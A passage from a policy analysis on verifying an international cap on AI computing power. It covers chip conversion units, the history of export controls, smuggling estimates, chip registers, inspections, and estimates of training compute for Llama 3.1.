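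| Chip | 16-bit speed | Best low-precision speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 (0.32) | 624 at 8 bits (0.32) | 2.0 (0.6) |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 (1) | 1,979 at 8 bits (1) | 3.35 (1) |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (0.15) | 296 at 8 bits (0.15) | 4.0 (1.2) |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 (2.3) | 9,000 at 4 bits (4.5) | 8.0 (2.4) |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 (0.93) | 1,836 at 8 bits (0.93) | 1.6 (0.5) |

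The B200 counts for 2.3 or 4.5 H100s, depending on the precision. The higher figure compares 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100, which has no fast 4-bit mode. That comparison is fair for a company that runs its models at 4 bits, but it overstates the B200's advantage for one that trains at 16 bits. TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length, gives 2.3 at either precision because 2,250 × 16 and 9,000 × 4 both equal 36,000. The Google chip counts for nearly one H100 by speed but only half of one by bandwidth, whereas the H20 counts for more by bandwidth than by speed.

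These differences do not cancel out in a national total, because countries own different mixes of chips. Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. Suppose one country holds exactly that many and nothing else, and another holds 200,000 B200s:

| Measure | 1 million H20s | 200,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, or TPP | 150,000 H100-equivalents | 455,000 |
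| Best low-precision speed | 150,000 | 910,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 million | 480,000 |

The second country has three times as many H100-equivalents as the first when chips are converted by 16-bit speed, but less than half as many when they are converted by bandwidth. If a treaty limited each country to 500,000 H100-equivalents, both would comply under 16-bit speed. Only the second would violate the limit under low-precision speed, and only the first would under bandwidth. Each government would know before the negotiations which measure suited it, so the conversion rule is likely to be one of the most contested parts of the treaty.

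Published comparisons between countries also require converting different chips into one unit. In a November 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Anyone using such a figure in a negotiation needs to know which property of the chips it compares.

### Thirty years of export-control units

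Export officials needed a unit like this long before AI chips. According to the reference article *Adjusted Peak Performance*, the United States introduced composite theoretical performance in 1993 and replaced it in April 2006. The 1993 unit counted millions of theoretical operations per second and gave longer numbers more weight, though the weight rose less steeply with length than it does under TPP. A 64-bit operation counted 1.5 times as much as a 32-bit one, compared with twice as much under TPP.

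In 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer above 7,000 units. The government raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, to 28,000 in two steps in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001 and to 190,000 in January 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. Ordinary business computers kept getting faster, and a limit that covers ordinary computers mostly creates paperwork. Buyers could also link many permitted machines together.

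Adjusted peak performance, the unit from 2006, was meant to better predict how well a computer could handle complex calculations such as simulating nuclear weapons. It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The weights roughly accounted for the gap between peak and delivered speed. The limit for computers rose from 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second at the start to 12.5 trillion by 2016. Intel still lists a value for each of its processors, and AMD (2026) published a new set in April.

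For AI chips, this unit would give absurd results, because makers have been giving up 64-bit speed to make room for low-precision arithmetic. By the commonly quoted peaks, a B200 performs about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the older H100 performs 67 trillion. A cap in this unit would therefore count a B200 as about 40% less computing power than an H100.

Officials had to raise the limits because they applied to each machine, and the typical machine improved. A cap on the total across all machines would avoid this problem, because a faster chip would use up more of its owner's permits and the limit could stay the same. But a change in what people use computers for could just as easily make the cap's unit the wrong thing to count, as it did with 64-bit arithmetic.

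The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began the rules for AI chips. It scored chips by multiplying bits by trillions of operations per second. Companies complained that there were several ways to calculate the number of operations. The bureau agreed, and a year later it replaced the score with TPP and a stricter definition. According to KPMG, a separate part of the 2022 package defined a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet.

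### Chips designed to fit the rule

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with its links slowed in the same way, and its TPP was still more than three times the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the two chips brought in about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips until the government banned them in October 2023.

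In the 2023 rule, the bureau explained that some chips outside the original control offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the link-speed test, so slowing a chip's links no longer kept it outside the control, and added a test of performance density.

Nvidia's next design was the H20. At 148 × 16, its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins for chips of modest density. Chips above 1,600 also fall into that tier if their density is 3.2 or more. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its calculating power removed, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, which is also just under the threshold. The rule covered calculating speed but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia cut the speed to 15% of the H100's and raised the bandwidth by a fifth. This made the H20 weak for training but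 very good for generating text. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as a chip "designed specifically to comply" with the thresholds. Nvidia sold it from February 2024 until April 2025, when the government stopped the sales. Later that year the administration announced that it would approve them again.

Under a cap, every chipmaker would have the same incentive Nvidia had, but for chips sold to all its customers instead of to one country. If permits were based on TPP, an H20 would need only 15% as many permits as an H100, even though it generates text slightly faster for small groups of users. That may be acceptable if the cap is meant to slow the training of new models, but it is a serious loophole if the cap is meant to limit how many AI workers a country can run.

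The current rule for sales to China also measures memory bandwidth. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Other applications face a presumption of denial. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for case-by-case review. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The bureau counts bandwidth to memory inside and outside the package, except what it already counts as link bandwidth, so chipmakers cannot avoid the limit by moving memory.

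Under the 2026 rule, the maker's own figures are also no longer enough. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in any party to the sale must test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory size are no higher than the exporter stated. A cap would need the same check, because a maker whose customers pay for permits by the unit would have good reason to understate its chips' specifications.

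American rules have also used TPP to limit totals. A January 2025 rule gave most countries an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but parts of it remained in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations as of August 2026. Those parts require exporters of AI chips to add up the TPP of every chip in an application, separately for each country that has an allocation. The China rule also limits a total: an exporter may send China at most half of the TPP that it has shipped to American customers. Because that limit applies to each product separately, counting chips would give the same result.

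### China's 32-bit totals

China uses a different conversion for its national statistics on computing capacity. Li and colleagues describe a method, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, that rates every processor by its theoretical peak speed with 32-bit numbers and reports the total in exaFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. Operators report every quarter. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of the machine rooms, randomly chosen, and provincial authorities check electricity and data-traffic meters.

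The method's strength is that it covers general-purpose processors as well as AI chips, and the same formula has been easy to apply across thousands of sites. But 32-bit speed is a poor guide to performance on AI work, which mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An H20 peaks at 44 trillion operations per second on its ordinary 32-bit circuits and an H100 at 67 trillion, so this method counts an H20 as 0.66 of an H100, compared with 0.15 and 1.2 under the earlier methods.

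A foreign negotiator would also have trouble translating a Chinese total. One exaFLOPS equals about 15,000 H100s if the statisticians use the chips' ordinary 32-bit circuits, but only about 2,000 if they use the matrix circuits, which run a shortened 32-bit format at about 495 trillion operations per second. The method also counts planned capacity and sites under construction, so the negotiator would need a breakdown by status as well as the formula. For a cap, it would be safer to ask each operator for a list of chips by model and apply one conversion to all the lists than to convert one country's total into the other's unit.

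### Metering what chips deliver

Li and colleagues, at KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai, want to replace peak figures with what they call deliverable compute. They designed their unit for a market in which many owners rent out chips of different makes. It starts with a weighted score for each chip, relative to an H100: 35% for 16-bit speed, 25% for memory bandwidth, 20% for memory size, 15% for link bandwidth and 5% for energy efficiency. For an H20, with 96 gigabytes of memory, links as fast as the H100's and a power rating of 400 watts, the calculation is

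0.35 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 1.19 + 0.20 × 1.20 + 0.15 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.75.

The system then multiplies the score by factors for link quality, overheating, faults and how much of the machine is already busy. Most of these change from minute to minute. A data sheet never changes, so a formula that uses only the data sheet can't account for a chip overheating or breaking down. Li and colleagues present this as a formal result. It is nearly true by definition, but it is a fair objection to paying for capacity by the data sheet.

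Li and colleagues tried the system on ten servers with eight chips each, a mixture of Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and Muxi models. The servers scored 59.5 units in total. The scores the researchers had calibrated from experience differed from those their formula gives from data sheets by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200 and by 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. For Huawei's Ascend 910B and Muxi's C500, they differed by about 31% in the opposite direction. The researchers take this as evidence that data sheets are inadequate. That may be right, but they also state that nobody can reproduce the calibrated scores from the data sheets, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the chips and how much from the calibration.

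A study from Alibaba that they cite gives better evidence for the general point. It followed 155,410 of the company's chips for six months and found that only 68% were allocated to jobs, because others were on the wrong machines, lacked general-purpose processors to work with or were held in reserve.

Deliverable compute is the wrong quantity for a cap, however, because it measures what a machine can do at this moment, which is useful to a buyer of computing time, while an inspector needs to know what the machine could do if the owner tried. The formula gives a busy or overheated machine a lower score because it has less available capacity, so an owner could save on permits by keeping the machines hot on the day of the inspection. The safeguards are also designed to catch owners who exaggerate, as they have reason to do in a market. Li and colleagues propose surprise tests with penalties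 for owners whose machines turn out slower than they claimed. Under a cap, owners gain by understating what their machines can do, and they can easily fail a speed test on purpose.

H100s already have counters for operations and memory traffic, as Ansari notes, but chipmakers built these for debugging, and software can access them. The counters would help a cooperative operator report its use but would not establish a chip's capacity.

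### Fixing, testing or revising the conversion

The simplest conversion is a fixed reference chip. The drafters define one unit as 15,800 TPP, the score of an H100, and never change the definition, which still works after the H100 goes out of production. If everyone later prefers to count in B200s, all scores and the cap fall by the same factor of 2.3, so nobody's share changes. Amazon's cloud business once rated its servers against a processor from 2006 or 2007, but eventually dropped the unit as hardware changed. The unit failed less because the reference was old than because a single number for one kind of processor no longer described what customers were buying. A fixed unit of TPP could fail in the same way if makers keep building chips like the H20.

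A basket of workloads would measure how chips perform on actual jobs. A laboratory would run an agreed set of jobs on each model of chip, such as training one model, generating text with another and processing long documents, and average the results relative to an H100. The industry already runs such tests. MLPerf fixes the models, data and accuracy targets so that makers compete on equal terms, and Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A basket would rate the H20 more sensibly than TPP does.

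They also go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a continually updated benchmark, says that companies submit software built for the test that does not reflect real performance. Those companies wanted their chips to look fast, but under a cap they would want them to look slow, and could perhaps achieve this by delaying good software until after the official test. The laboratory would have to write its own software or accept the best result that anyone has achieved. The second option seems more robust, because a customer who boasts about a chip's speed would expose a maker that had understated it.

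An index of specifications, like the one from Li and colleagues, is a compromise between the two. It uses data-sheet figures but includes memory and links. The danger is in the weights. Li and colleagues report a rival index from May 2026, by Kohlenberg, with weights of 50% for AI speed, 10% for the speed of general-purpose processors, 20% for memory size and 20% for memory bandwidth. For an H100 the sum is

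0.50 × 989 + 0.10 × 120 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.20 × 3,350 = 1,192.5.

The bandwidth term contributes 670 of that, or 56% of the score, although its stated weight is 20%. This is because the formula adds trillions of operations to gigabytes per second without first dividing each by a reference value. If Kohlenberg had written the bandwidth in terabytes per second, it would have contributed almost nothing. Drafters should check any index by calculating each part's share of a typical chip's score.

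Li and colleagues divide each figure by the H100's before adding them up. But with a sum of ratios, changing the reference chip later can change how other chips score relative to each other, if the new reference improved more in some respects than in others. Moving from the H100 to the B200 would make little difference, because the B200 is between 1.6 and 2.4 times as good in every respect that the index covers. A future reference chip might improve less evenly. Multiplying the ratios together, each raised to the power of its weight, removes the problem, because a new reference then scales every score by the same factor. It also penalises unbalanced chips, so the H20's score falls from 0.75 to 0.52. Which of the two scores is more accurate depends on the job the chip is used for.

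Someone will eventually want to revise any conversion formula, and the hard part will be deciding how to treat chips that companies already own. Suppose a regulator has been scoring the H20 at 0.15 and decides that 0.75 is fairer. A company with 100,000 of them has 15,000 permits and now needs 75,000. It can buy the other 60,000, at a higher price because its competitors are buying too, or switch off 80,000 chips. If the regulator applies the new score only to chips registered from then on, the company needs no extra permits for its old chips, but the country stays above its intended limit until they wear out, typically after three to six years by Epoch AI's estimate. Climate agreements have a similar problem when scientists revise their estimates of how much warming a gas causes. The most likely compromise is to revise scores on a published timetable, say every two or three years, and apply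 them to new chips at once and to old chips after a delay.

Negotiators could also avoid weights by setting two caps, one on total TPP and one on total memory bandwidth, and requiring every holder to stay within both. They would then not have to decide how many bytes per second are worth one operation. The American rule for China already tests each chip on both figures. In the example above, the country with a million H20s would hit the bandwidth cap, while the country with 200,000 B200s would come closer to the TPP cap. Two caps would require two sets of permits and more bookkeeping, but inspectors would need no new information, because both figures can be looked up from the model number. A maker could also no longer get a chip past the rule by cutting its computing speed and keeping its memory fast.

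## Counting chips and keeping the count accurate

Even a good conversion formula gives the wrong total if chips are missing from the list. Keeping a complete list is easier for AI chips than for most goods because few companies can make them and few buildings can house large numbers of them.

### Why AI chips can be counted

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that calculates, and dominates the packaging step that joins the logic to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record nearly every chip before it reached a buyer. The main exception is Huawei, which relies largely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so a worldwide count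 would need China's consent to inspections there. A secret factory for advanced chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

The chips are also expensive. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts AI chips in general at tens of thousands of dollars each. Owners already list equipment this valuable for their accountants and insurers, and manufacturers give it serial numbers.

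Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building itself needs only about 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

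Nobody had tried to hide the sites in that sample. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberate concealment could keep facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden.

### How many chips there are and who owns them

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which works mainly from chipmakers' revenue, average prices and analysts' reports. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, based on the chips' 8-bit speed. Koopmanschap and Barten give the total as 20.2 million "chips", but that figure matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is smaller. Nvidia, the largest maker, had shipped about 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's by October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales.

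| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave, which rents out chips | 0.85 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.1 million |
| Everyone else, including buyers of smuggled chips | 3.4 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

Epoch AI calculated that the five companies in the first row held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A register could cover most of the world's capacity with accurate lists from these five companies. The last row is harder to cover because it includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, and nobody has published a full breakdown.

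For most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% confidence interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. For the chips that Google designs, the central estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Bookkeeping errors can matter as much. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to the world total, which had been about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, too high because the researchers had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category.

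Even a 1% error in the count would be serious for a cap. One percent of the 2025 stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they could complete 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in 29 days.

The total is also growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total tripled in 2025, so it must have grown by about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If additions grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would come to about 33 million and bring the total to more than 50 million. A register that began with a perfect count in January 2026 and recorded nothing new would by now be missing well over half of the world's capacity.

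### Declaring the existing stock

A register would start with each owner declaring its chips by model, serial number and site, and saying who uses them. The user matters because developers rent much of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware, so a register that recorded only owners would list very little of it under OpenAI's name.

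Honest owners can still make mistakes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, so both parties might declare the same chips, or each might leave it to the other. The word "GPU" can also be ambiguous. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had been wrong to call a Blackwell chip one GPU because it contains two. On the form, owners should count each sealed package as one chip and list its serial number, so that duplicate numbers would reveal double declarations.

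Chips bought before the register began are the hardest to find, because sellers had no duty to record where they went. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner outside China. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres house only 15% of the total. The researchers looked only for the largest sites, and a government with legal powers would do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million H100-equivalents would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

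Permit rules affect how honestly owners declare their chips. Owners have a reason to hide old chips if they must buy a permit for each one, and a reason to invent chips or declare broken ones if the government gives them free permits for whatever they declare. Invented chips are easier to catch, because an inspector can ask to see them.

### Comparing declarations with production and sales

Inspectors can check declarations against the materials that went into the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components describes a model that could be adapted for this. The model estimates how many chips of each type makers produced, calculates the silicon wafers, packaging and memory those chips needed, and compares those amounts with the supply of each component.

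Suppose the memory makers sold 8 million stacks of memory for a chip that uses eight, enough for at most 1 million chips. If the chip's designer declares 930,000 and the packaging plant reports scrapping 50,000, another 20,000 are unexplained. They could be in a warehouse, or someone could have sold them off the books. The least reliable figure is the scrap rate, which manufacturers treat as a trade secret and which changes as a production line matures. Inspectors would have to count the scrap themselves, because an error of one percentage point would hide 10,000 chips, enough for a large data centre.

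Sales records have gaps too. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership. After leaving the maker, chips often go to a server assembler and can take weeks or months to come into use. If the world added 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and each spent five weeks in transit, about 1.3 million were in transit at any time. An inspector who compared the makers' sales with the chips installed in data centres would find the chips in transit missing, even though nobody had done anything wrong.

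Power and revenue can also be used to check a single company's chip count. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From the growth over that year, Epoch AI calculated 1,472 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server, and a separate calculation from server specifications gave 1,454. Epoch AI then used CoreWeave's power figures to estimate how many chips it had in 2025. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned $4.93 billion that year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

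An inspector could use the same ratio to check a declared chip count. A site that declares 50,000 H100s needs about 74 megawatts for its computers when they are busy. If the computers draw 100 megawatts, the site may have about 18,000 more H100s than it declared. This works only for chips that are running, so the inspector would miss unused chips in storage.

### Recording transfers

Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell. Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and argues that the chip rules would be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories and they belong to bigger companies. If the seller and the buyer both have to report each sale, a chip that the seller reports sending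 but the buyer does not report receiving shows up as an unmatched entry.

But the buyer may be a front. American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to an intermediary that sent servers on to China. The seller and the intermediary would both have reported their sale correctly. To catch this, an inspector would have had to visit the intermediary or notice that, as the indictment says, it lacked the space to use what it was buying.

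Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The researchers used two methods. They added up the known cases, which come to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

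The first method depends mostly on a guess about what share of smuggling becomes known. The researchers assumed between 10% and 80%, with a central value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true figure is near 80%, the known cases account for most of the smuggling. The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that disagreement was very unlikely. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, also falls within the range.

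Dealers need to find customers, so some of the trade is visible. Researchers for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers' stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Inspectors could watch such marketplaces for serial numbers and prices, since a high price for unregistered chips suggests they are scarce.

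Smuggling under export controls is only a rough guide to smuggling under a cap. The controls required American exporters to check their customers, but no worldwide register existed and selling the chips within China was legal. A cap agreed by the United States and China would close that market. It would also create new buyers, because a company anywhere could avoid paying for a permit by using an unregistered chip.

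### Inspecting sites and checking location

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. They can draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia could catalogue only the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established where the other 37% went. Checking a random sample of ten serial numbers would have had a 99% chance of revealing a shortfall that large. If only 1% of the chips were missing, an inspector would need to check 300 for a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall.

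This kind of sample cannot find undeclared chips. To find those, inspectors have to walk through the building, compare the racks with the floor plan and check the power supply. They also can't rely on labels. Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to Congress cited a report that smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other servers before inspections. A better check is to have the chip identify itself with a secret key that its maker built in.

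Chips with such a key could also report roughly where they are between visits. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes having a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message and reply cover the distance twice, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres from the server. That is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building it is in. A chip that stops replying might be broken, switched off or stolen, so an inspector would have to go and check.

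Most existing chips lack security features that would withstand attacks by a government. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) estimated that robust features would take two to five years to develop, but that weaker versions could be ready in months. Until robust features are available, the register depends on people visiting sites.

### Recording retirement

Outsiders know little about when chips go out of service. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that the stock has grown so fast that old chips make up a small part of it. For CoreWeave's early fleet of 17,000 GPUs, its researchers assumed that half had been retired by the end of 2023. Under a cap that holds the total steady, replacements would make up a much larger share of purchases, and ignoring retirements would make the count inaccurate.

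Owners can also cheat by reporting working chips as scrapped, which frees their permits for other chips. An inspector might notice that one company reports scrapping its chips much earlier than its competitors do, or might find a chip at a repair shop whose serial number is listed as scrapped. The simplest safeguard is to release the permit only after an inspector has seen the silicon destroyed or the maker has confirmed that it took the chip back. Owners who want to keep old chips in reserve could store them under seal, but the register should still count those chips because an owner could break the seal in minutes.

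### The limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored sites

The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues would make AI chips easier to count by consolidating them. Each country would have to bring nearly all of its AI chips, and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

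The drafters chose 16 to fit the treaty's limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup>. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so hardly any hobbyist would own that many.

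The drafters accept that the limit will be hard to enforce. They judge that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to work from sales records, interviews with technicians and a legal duty to report. The drafters also discuss staggering the declarations, so that owners would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would match the inspectors' growing capacity, but it would give owners of smaller sites more time to hide their chips.

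One critic argued in an online discussion that 16 is "a bit too low". The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With 16 H100s at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each and 50% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a job achieves), such a run would take

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 6.25 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds,

or about 1,980 years. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the critic thought it would be enough to keep them 50 years out of reach. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that would permit 64 H100s per site. Another commenter added that 16 chips would not have enough memory for a frontier run anyway. Frontier runs have grown since then. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would take the same 16 chips about 3,700 years.

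One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement comes from the target. The treaty prohibits training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a five-hundredth of the critic's figure, and developers can now train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed. On those assumptions, the critic's 64 H100s would reach the prohibited level in six months. The allowance for better algorithms also looks too small. At the nine-month doubling rate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, a tenfold improvement takes two and a half years. (The treaty would ban much AI research to slow this down.)

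The critic is right that a limit of 16 would be needlessly strict under a looser treaty. If the prohibited level were 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, as Aguirre and also Miotti and colleagues propose, a site would need 16,000 H100s to reach it in two years, and inspectors could probably find most sites of that size. The limit for unmonitored sites therefore has to be based on the training limit. Neither limit caps the number of small sites, and spreading training over many of them weakens any per-site limit.

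The draft is less strict about single chips. It asks governments only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to spot new clusters, because the drafters expect few chips to remain outside clusters once inspectors have catalogued them. That seems optimistic. If 1% of the 2025 stock stayed outside the declared facilities, it could fill 12,500 sites with 16 H100s each.

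### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming computers also contain GPUs, which the stock estimates leave out. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card is about as fast as an H100 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But it has 16 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, reads that memory more slowly, and is slower at the low-precision arithmetic that AI mostly uses. One of the drafters agreed that the best consumer cards are probably less than ten times worse than an H100, and expected the treaty to control the desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI. He roughly estimated that ordinary laptops are between 3 and 300 times worse. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a technical body.

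That body would have to decide about cases like a gaming café. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700 by commonly quoted peak performance figures, or 0.42 of an H100, so a café with 38 of them on its network would be over the limit of 16. Its owner has no interest in training AI, and the cards' smaller memory and slow connections would make them much worse at it than their TPP suggests. Exempting all gaming cards would spare the café, but a company could then fill a warehouse with them. A rule based on use, such as an exemption for cards in computers that customers sit at, would require an inspector to visit.

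Registering every phone and laptop would be impractical and probably unnecessary. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could organise in secret. The estimate depends on the total capacity of consumer hardware, which at current growth rates would double by the mid-2030s, or much sooner if AI speeds up manufacturing. A register could leave out ordinary devices for now but still require makers to report how many of each device they sell, so that inspectors would see the total rising.

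## Measuring the calculations used by a training run or a company

A register of chips lists a company's hardware, but a limit on calculations also requires a record of how the company used it. A training run can involve 10<sup>25</sup> operations, too many to observe directly, so developers estimate the total, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the time their chips spent on the run. The two methods use almost entirely different inputs, so an inspector can check one against the other.

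### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough figures about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. The model is small by the standards of late 2026, but the largest developers rarely publish such figures for newer models.

The first estimate needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, with each parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. The usual formula is therefore

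training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The hardware estimate multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100s, or 78 days for the 16,384 chips it used at the largest scale. It trained with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and its utilisation was between 38% and 43% depending on how it arranged the chips. At 40%, and with 3,600 seconds in an hour, the total is

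(30.84 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × 3,600 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

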